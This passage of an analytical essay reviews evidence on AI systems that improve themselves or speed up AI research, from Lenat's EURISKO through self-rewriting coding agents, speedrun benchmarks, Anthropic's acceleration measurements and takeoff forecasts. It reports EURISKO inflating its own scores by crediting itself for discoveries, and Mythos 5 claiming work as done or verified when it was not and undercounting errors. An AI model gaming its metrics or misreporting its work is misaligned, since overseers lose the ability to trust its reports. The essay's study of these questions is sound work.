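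Yudkowsky predicted that a single intelligence would improve in a burst and then level off, while a varied community would progress steadily. The comparison is uneven, because the people had many months and METR's setup probably wasted money on experiments. Other AI results have also been small. *Aster* (2026) lists speedups of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% from three AI systems that set records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two AI agents in a related contest limited mostly to the training method. The better agent reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930.

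Different AI systems find different things. In METR's test, Opus 4.8 gained most from rearranging the training schedule, while GPT-5.5 found a faster way to load the data. Another system, Station, discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that the human contestants had missed for months.

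## What self-improving programs have done

The AI agents in these contests worked on another model's training, not on their own code. A few programs have worked on themselves. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about one of them, EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built because an earlier program of his had stalled.

### AM and EURISKO

The earlier program, AM, was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford, finished in 1976. It started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, but no concept of number, and around 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding and judging new concepts. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. After AM had developed numbers from sets and divisors from multiplication, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. It then conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes.

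After a while AM found little else of interest. Lenat attributed this to its heuristics, which suited set theory but became less useful the further AM moved away from it. AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, so it could not improve the way it searched.

In EURISKO, Lenat stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, as a list of labelled properties: when to use the heuristic, what it does, and how valuable its results have been. This allowed one heuristic to operate on another. If a heuristic applied very often but rarely produced anything useful, another might generate a narrower version, which EURISKO would test and score. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that heuristics that apply to any domain can apply to the domain of heuristics, and so improve themselves.

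EURISKO's best-known success was in a spaceship war game, where its fleet designs won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Lenat let the program run overnight and weeded out the poor results in the morning. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

EURISKO also found ways to raise its scores without achieving anything. One heuristic looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of their creators, which made it look valuable too. Lenat later traced much of AM's success to the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a short mathematical definition often gives another meaningful definition. EURISKO could rewrite its own heuristics, but a small change to a long heuristic usually gave nonsense, so it relied on Lenat to devise a vocabulary in which heuristics were short.

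Lenat concluded that such programs stop making discoveries because they have too little knowledge. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense facts by hand in a formal language. The aim was for the program to eventually have enough knowledge to learn by reading. Hanson cited Lenat's conclusion in 1998. Yudkowsky blamed EURISKO's inability to program new domains for itself, which more facts would not fix. He accepted that common-sense knowledge might be important but thought nobody could implement it as a semantic net, a web of labelled links between concepts.

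The two diagnoses overlap, because in each new field Lenat had to supply both the facts and the vocabulary for them. Later evidence partly supports both. Language models can attempt programming problems that nobody has described to them in special terms, and they were trained on an enormous amount of text, so Lenat seems to have been right about how much knowledge is needed. But they didn't get that knowledge from a hand-built net, and a change of architecture, the Transformer, did much to make the learning practical.

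### Degrees of self-improvement

Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) sorts programs that change themselves into three levels. Self-modification changes the code without making it better, as when a computer virus disguises itself. Self-improvement tunes the program but keeps its basic algorithm, and returns diminish once the program has made the easy gains. Recursive self-improvement increases the program's ability to improve itself, and can replace the original algorithm with a completely different one several times.

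A compiler that compiles itself might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second. Its loop gain, the ratio of each improvement to the one before, would be about 0.15, and after a few more passes it would stop getting faster. Yampolskiy theorizes that a true recursive self-improver would escape diminishing returns and make ever larger improvements, which requires a gain above 1. This standard is strict because it excludes a program with a gain of 0.9, which also gets better at improving itself. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of a true recursive self-improver.

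He also separates direct self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes, from indirect forms, such as a team of people and programs. EURISKO was part of such a team, because Lenat weeded out some of its results each morning.

### A language model that rewrites its scaffolding

The first experiments with language models left the model alone and improved the scaffolding around it. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way of scoring it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself code, it can work on itself:

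Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the average quality of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of sample tasks. So the improver improved itself, except for its most important component, the language model, which never changed.

The main task was to predict whether an undisclosed subset of the digits in a string of ten 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A few of the examples provided had wrong labels. With GPT-4, the original improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs rose during one to three rounds of self-improvement. The model came up with several well-known search methods, such as keeping a list of the best attempts so far and improving them.

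Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, on five tasks it had not seen. It scored 75% on random logic puzzles, where the original improver scored 21%, but only 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations, where the original scored 20.6%. The new improver's way of searching for better code evidently carried over to new tasks, though how much it helped depended heavily on the problem.

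The same loop made the improver worse when it ran on weaker models. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell over successive rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly. Some of these changes did little harm to the short programs in the sample task but broke the longer improver, which then had to produce the next version. With the open model Mixtral, the score fell more gradually, partly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

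This result is the closest these early experiments came to Yudkowsky's threshold, since scores fell over successive rounds with GPT-3.5 but rose for at least a few rounds with the more capable GPT-4. GPT-3.5 started with the higher score, 65%, so a worse first improver doesn't explain its decline. But a few rounds are too few to tell a gain above 1 from a gain of 0.5. Even with GPT-4, individual runs sometimes got worse, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can become better at the sample tasks without becoming better at improving itself.

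### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for most changes to an AI, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the modified agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive with its score. The system tends to pick agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance of being picked, so the system can go back and develop a version that looked unpromising at first.

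After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, its score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The smaller gain on the full set is a reason for caution about all results of this kind, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

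The agents built themselves finer editing tools, made several attempts at each problem and had a model choose among them. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent got worse twice, around rounds 4 and 56, before reaching new highs, and one agent in the archive became the ancestor of a large burst of further improvements. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could only build on the latest version, the agents improved very little, because a single bad change made every later improvement harder.

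In their other comparison, which matters more for the argument, they had the original agent make every change, so the agent doing the modifying never improved. Scores rose in the early rounds, but the gains quickly tapered off, while the full system kept improving. Both versions used the same language model, so the extra progress must have come from agents that had become better at modifying agents. This is good evidence that the feedback exists, but it doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains; one run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

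In this system the improver changed its own tools and working methods, but not the language model or the procedure for choosing which agents to develop. Later projects have loosened the second restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it makes modifications, and it has improved in more than one domain. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring the "metaproductivity" of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This is a sensible refinement, because an agent's own test score is a poor measure of how good its successors will be. Another system in the survey, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task.

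### Why a fixed model makes a plateau likely

Better tools let a language model make fuller use of its existing abilities. Suppose a model starts by solving 20% of a benchmark and could solve 60% with the best possible tools. If each round of tool-building closes a fifth of the remaining gap, the score rises to 28%, 34% and 40% in the first three rounds and reaches 56% after ten. The next ten rounds add less than 4 points. An agent that becomes a better toolmaker might close a third of the gap each round, but it would only approach the same 60% limit faster.

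The model must also be able to propose each further improvement and implement it correctly. EURISKO's heuristics were similarly limited. They could vary anything that Lenat's vocabulary could express, but very little else.

When Zhang and colleagues put other models into the agents, the results fitted this picture. The improved agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model inside the agent | Original agent | Improved agent |
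|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |

The newer Claude model did no better than the older one with the original tools but much better with the improved tools, even though no agent had used the newer model during the search. The model and its tools seem to be complements, so improving only one of them eventually stops helping.

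An agent can often raise this ceiling somewhat by making more attempts with the same model, but each problem then takes more computing power, which leaves less for the search if the total is fixed. Some of the flattening also occurs because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%. A more thorough solution is for the agent to rewrite the script that trains its model. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as future work and say they didn't try it because of the cost of training.

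### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, indirectly sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it uses. The Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. One of the programs was a kernel (a small routine that runs on the chips) that Google used to multiply matrices when training Gemini. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

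The model that found the saving therefore slightly reduced the time needed to train its own successors. This is a feedback loop, but people ran most of it, and DeepMind said each round took months. At 1% a round, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time. It may take fewer, because DeepMind could find savings in many other routines as well. The gain would still be only in efficiency until someone used the saved computing power to build a more capable model. METR classes AlphaEvolve's kernels with other anecdotes about what AI contributes to AI research, which seems about right for a single result of this size.

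### Karpathy's automated research

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, let an AI agent experiment with the training of a small language model for two days. According to Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent could edit only one file. It made a change, trained the model briefly, and kept the change if the score improved. It used a record of all the earlier experiments to plan the next one. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, one of which added a missing multiplier to the attention mechanism, an omission Karpathy had overlooked.

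Karpathy then applied these changes to a model with twice as many layers. His nanochat project keeps a public record of how long eight H100 chips take to train a model that matches GPT-2, so readers can compare the agent's contribution with the human ones. The first five entries below come from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, and the last comes from the software company Apidog.

| Entry (2026) | Main change | Found by | Training time | Cut |
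|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting point | Karpathy | 3.04 hours | |
| 2 February | Less precise arithmetic | Karpathy | 2.91 hours | 4% |
| 5 February | Larger batches of data | Karpathy | 2.76 hours | 5% |
| 3 March | A different collection of text | A user of the project | 2.02 hours | 27% |
| 9 March | About 20 small changes | AI agent | 1.80 hours | 11% |
| Mid-March | More changes of the same kind | AI agent | 1.65 hours | 8% |

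The agent's first cut was larger than either of Karpathy's in February, but it was made up of changes that averaged about 0.6% each. The largest step came from the new collection of text. Karpathy had tried other collections several times without success before a user suggested this one. The agent could not have found it, because the rules kept it away from the data. An AI confined to one part of a system can run out of improvements there while a large one remains in another part, so its progress can be limited by its access as well as by its intelligence.

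Two rounds are too few to show whether the agent's gains were levelling off. Even if they were not, they did not make the agent better at research, because it was adjusting a different and much less sophisticated model, as Kahn (2026) points out in *The Karpathy Loop*.

Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for model designs that companies had used for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were useless by comparison because his agent could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. He expected all the leading laboratories to adopt the approach, with groups of agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones. He conceded this would be far more complex than editing his 630 lines of code, but called it "just engineering". That may well be true for anything that takes little compute to measure, a condition he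 set himself, but this excludes ideas that help only in very large training runs.

### Stronger models in the same loop

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a more intelligent AI finding improvements that a less intelligent one would miss. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested something close to this by giving 18 models the same research task, in 153 runs. The agents had to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small GPT model, mainly by changing the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training. They started from 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600, which the agents couldn't look up because they had no internet access.

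The table shows some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after one day | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (better of two set-ups) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
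| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7% | 1.6 days |

Stronger models clearly went further. Prime Intellect extended only the promising runs, which exaggerates the final differences, but in all three families shown here the newer model was already ahead after one day. Outside these families, Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5, though its run lasted little more than half a day. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal numbers of experiments. Results vary a lot from run to run, so the order of models with similar scores means little.

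Fable 5's progress slowed but didn't stop. It saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the following week or so, an average of about 37 a day. Opus 4.8 was steadier, saving 110 steps on the first day and about 80 on each of the next two. None of the agents was improving itself, so one would expect diminishing returns here even if self-improving agents would accelerate.

Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's picture of a community of equal minds that all stop at the same place. Prime Intellect's earlier test, documented in *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, suggests that progress depends heavily on outside ideas. Its agents tuned and combined known methods well but needed new human records to keep improving. GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in that test, but only to 3,234 in a later one without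 internet access. The two tests differed in other ways, such as how long the agents worked, but the gap is large.

By April 2026, four official records of the main NanoGPT speedrun credited both an AI agent and a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and all as borrowed or adapted, but added that a random handful of recent human records would get much the same ratings.

The best models in Prime Intellect's test stood out for how they handled evidence. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one poor result, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tuned under an earlier recipe, and Kimi K3 removed two techniques behind its previous record once a newer change had made them useless. Each success had changed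 how useful the other ideas on the list were, a possibility Hanson allowed for in 1998 when he said that an AI could re-rank its list as it went.

When Fable 5 could no longer find any single change that helped, it began to test pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that evolution almost never finds such pairs but that an intelligent designer could. Fable 5 found them among the settings of a small optimizer, which is far from redesigning a mind. Still, the pairs let it continue after a search that tried one change at a time would have stopped.

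## Whether more capable models speed up their own development

Prime Intellect's test compared models from several companies over a short period. Anthropic has tested its own models over a longer period, measuring how much each new Claude can speed up a program that trains a small language model. It reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes on a new model's abilities and risks.

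In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed a fault in the earlier results. The program had run on whichever type of processor was available, so the speedups depended partly on hardware. In June 2026 the company retested ten models on one type of processor, with about 30 trials each.

| Model | Release | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4.0 times |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3.3 times |
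| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 6.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 35.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 60.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 50.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 32.6 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | mid-2026 | 69.6 times |

The speedup rose about 18-fold in roughly a year, doubling every three months or so. For most of that time, Anthropic's index of general capability rose roughly linearly, so each extra point on the index tended to multiply the speedup rather than add a fixed amount to it. This is the closest thing to a measurement of Yudkowsky's de/di, which is large over this range.

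The last step is much smaller, with Mythos 5 making the program only 14% faster than Mythos Preview did. Mythos 5 also scored just 2.4 points higher on the index, and each score has a margin of error of about four points, so these two models give no usable estimate of the slope.

The task may also have so little waste left to remove that even a much better programmer couldn't achieve a much larger speedup. In a related test, models speed up a routine that runs on a chip. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of expert human work, 200-fold with 8 hours and 300-fold with 40 hours, so the last 32 hours increase the speedup by only 50%. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold and Mythos 5 reached 431-fold.

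Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 for a different reason. It usually judged its result good enough after one round of further improvements and stopped, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's. The test therefore measures persistence as well as skill.

Even a perfect version of this curve would show only how intelligence affects efficiency, not whether the saved computing power produces a better Claude. Every model also starts from the same slow program, while engineers have already worked for years on the code that trains a real Claude.

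### Tasks without a clear score

The curve ends with Mythos 5. Anthropic did not run these tests on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. It relies more on CoBench, a test that is closer to everyday research work. In CoBench, a model gets the code, logs and internal messages from a past moment in the company's history and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved.

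Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85% on a test of diagnosing real problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for its successor, Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased model known as Model 2. Although Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview, it was better at speeding up code.

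METR found a similar contrast when it tested Mythos 5.1. The model did much better than Fable 5 on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, possibly because its training had included similar tasks. It remained below expert level on an open-ended research project and at judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that much AI research resembles these weaker areas, because feedback is often scarce and takes a lot of resources to get, and researchers have to decide for themselves what to measure. If so, the fastest gains apply to only some of the work a self-improving AI would have to do.

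### Why five times the code need not mean five times the progress

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It allowed AI tools on some of their 246 tasks and forbade them on the rest. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) and *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describe the data it has gathered since. By early 2026 METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up, but the effect had become hard to measure because many of them no longer wanted to work without AI.

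Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites their estimates of about twofold with Opus 4.6 and fourfold with Mythos Preview. By October 2026, users of the company's best internal model estimated an average gain of about 12-fold, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

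These numbers deserve little weight. The October figures came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, partly because respondents made little effort and partly because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the trial shows how wrong such impressions can be.

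The same caution applies to the large share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. Suppose Claude makes coding five times as fast, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time. A project that took ten weeks now takes six, one for coding and five for everything else, so research is about 1.7 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only twice as fast, because researchers would spend as long as before choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

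The amount of code researchers write can be a clue to how their work has changed, according to a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, people who had spent half their time coding could at most double their code output, however much AI sped up their coding. A company whose researchers write much more than that must be using more code for each result. Some of the extra code may be worthwhile, such as better tools or tests of ideas that nobody would have bothered with before, but testing twice as many ideas may not produce twice as many good ones.

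AI can also add to the human part of the work. Anthropic looked for problems in 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5. In 41, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, it was monitoring a new release and reported no errors after checking for only one kind. When it investigated the resulting incident, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. People had to spend time catching these mistakes.

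Jones's equation suggests a further reason for the gap between productivity and progress. The pace of progress rises only in proportion to L^λ, where L is research labour. With the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, four times the labour gives 1.7 times the progress. Anthropic put the overall effect at less than twofold when its staff reported a fourfold gain. With the same λ, a 12-fold gain gives 2.6 times the progress. These are only illustrations, since a λ estimated from a chess program may not hold for language models, but they show that even accurate reports of huge individual gains would be compatible with modest acceleration.

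### How fast Anthropic has been improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which Tom Cunningham and colleagues published on 5 November, avoids some of these problems by measuring the company's overall progress. Over about eleven weeks, the researchers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 people. They found that Anthropic's models' scores on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz quotes their broader judgement that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

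METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. The computing power that researchers use for experiments could still be a cause, and Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to it. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On those figures, if the former pace was 1, AI adds about 0.7 and other causes add about 0.2. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

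The result surprised METR, because diminishing returns and the dependence on growing computing power should make a marked acceleration difficult unless other inputs grow a great deal. Its researchers explain this in a text that uncutnews.ch reprints in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They say they might be overestimating the change, for example because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. They might also be underestimating it, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

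Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

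Christiano predicted that progress would be about twice as fast as before once AI contributed as much as human researchers. If METR is right, Anthropic is approaching that point using AI that mostly assists people.

### A jump or a steeper slope

The data also bear on a disagreement between Yudkowsky, who expected capability to jump, and Hanson, who expected it to grow at a faster rate. Mythos Preview scored well above the previous trend in April 2026. Anthropic reasoned in the Mythos 5 card that if this were the start of a compounding acceleration, the next model should be even further above the old trend. Mythos 5 was about as far above it as Mythos Preview had been. The Mythos 5.1 card therefore describes a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

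In November, Anthropic revised its view and reported that a change in slope now fits the scores better than a single jump, according to the card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic estimates that the new pace is 1.88 times the old one, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28.

A jump and a steeper slope can look the same for months. Suppose the index normally rises by one point a month. If one developer's models jump five points and then improve at the old rate, while another's improve twice as fast with no jump, both will have gained ten points after five months. After ten months, the first will have gained 15 points and the second 20. Mowshowitz thinks a single jump could still explain the public models alone, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. The later data therefore favour Hanson's kind of change, at least on this index, though a few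 more months of data could change this again.

A steeper slope does not mean that the loop sustains itself. The index would rise along the same kind of line if better coding tools permanently doubled the speed of research and did nothing else. Anthropic was also still adding staff and hardware. A pace that kept rising with each new model would be stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic had published lower estimates of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the three figures don't form a trend.

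Anthropic expects the pace to rise further. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, it said in a securities filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for accelerated AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done.

### Which link people expect to fail

Experts brought together by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2025 disagreed about how likely automated research was to bring a rapid acceleration. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers regard AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Newer forecasts mostly accept that AI speeds up research but differ over what will limit it.

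Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. In the newsletter's *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that models are already improving themselves but that the process loses efficiency as it grows. AI is good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test, but building a leading model means balancing many goals. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the training after pretraining lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Running more agents also brings diminishing returns. One researcher can usefully direct three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of the same model tend to propose the same things.

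Lambert also applies Amdahl's law here. If people must do a tenth of the work themselves and agents can divide up the rest perfectly, three agents make a project 2.5 times as fast, 30 make it 7.7 times as fast and 300 make it 9.7 times as fast. The project can't become more than 10 times as fast, however many agents are added. This argument is convincing if people keep the same share of the work. The limit rises if AI takes over part of that tenth, but Lambert argues that people will continue to choose directions and allocate billions of dollars of computing power.

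Lambert's main doubt, then, is whether faster research leads to new ideas. Lambert expects progress to follow a series of S-curves, each of which feels exponential at the start. Larger models brought one by 2023 and reasoning brought another by 2025. Automating the workflow would bring a third in 2026, with no obvious successor of similar size. METR's doubling is compatible with this forecast, which allowed for a year or more of rapid progress. If the pace kept rising well beyond that, it would count against the forecast.

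Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expect the acceleration to continue. In December 2025 they published a model of takeoff in which AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The outcome then depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The model's curves are smooth, but some become extremely steep. Taste and computing power for experiments are the bottlenecks, but the model gives neither enough weight to rule out a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. However, *AI 2027* is a scenario with dates, so being early at one point is little evidence about its later, much steeper stages.

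The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved to a similar view in November 2026. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes Patel's new estimate that AI is "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away" from matching the best human AI researchers. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* also reports Patel's prediction that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

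A major reason for the change was how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. Patel expects a sharp acceleration, the closest of these forecasts to Yudkowsky's snap, which requires that no step in the loop remain a bottleneck for long. The comparison with mathematics helps show how suddenly AI can overtake experts, but it is a less reliable guide to AI research, because a computer can check a proof at once, whereas ideas for training large models are slow and expensive to test. METR's results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that this difference still matters.

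Ege Erdil, one of the economists who estimated the returns to software research, gave a longer timeline in a debate on 27 November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil had argued that AI researchers would run short of computing power for experiments, and that developing the abilities AI still lacked would take large increases in computing power. On this view, the need to test ideas limits progress, which would mostly accelerate gradually as hardware grows. A 20% chance of an explosion within about two years is still high for someone with a median of 2040, which implies that Erdil is quite uncertain how strong this bottleneck is.

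In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how soon AI's effects arrive. This is compatible with rapid acceleration inside a laboratory, so it answers a different question from Yudkowsky's. They also describe a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is more relevant to his question. If AI research depends heavily on open-ended judgement, that gap would weaken the self-improvement loop. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and their view fits gradual change better than a jump.

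People could also slow the loop deliberately. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would lengthen the generation time and allow at most four to six such steps a year.
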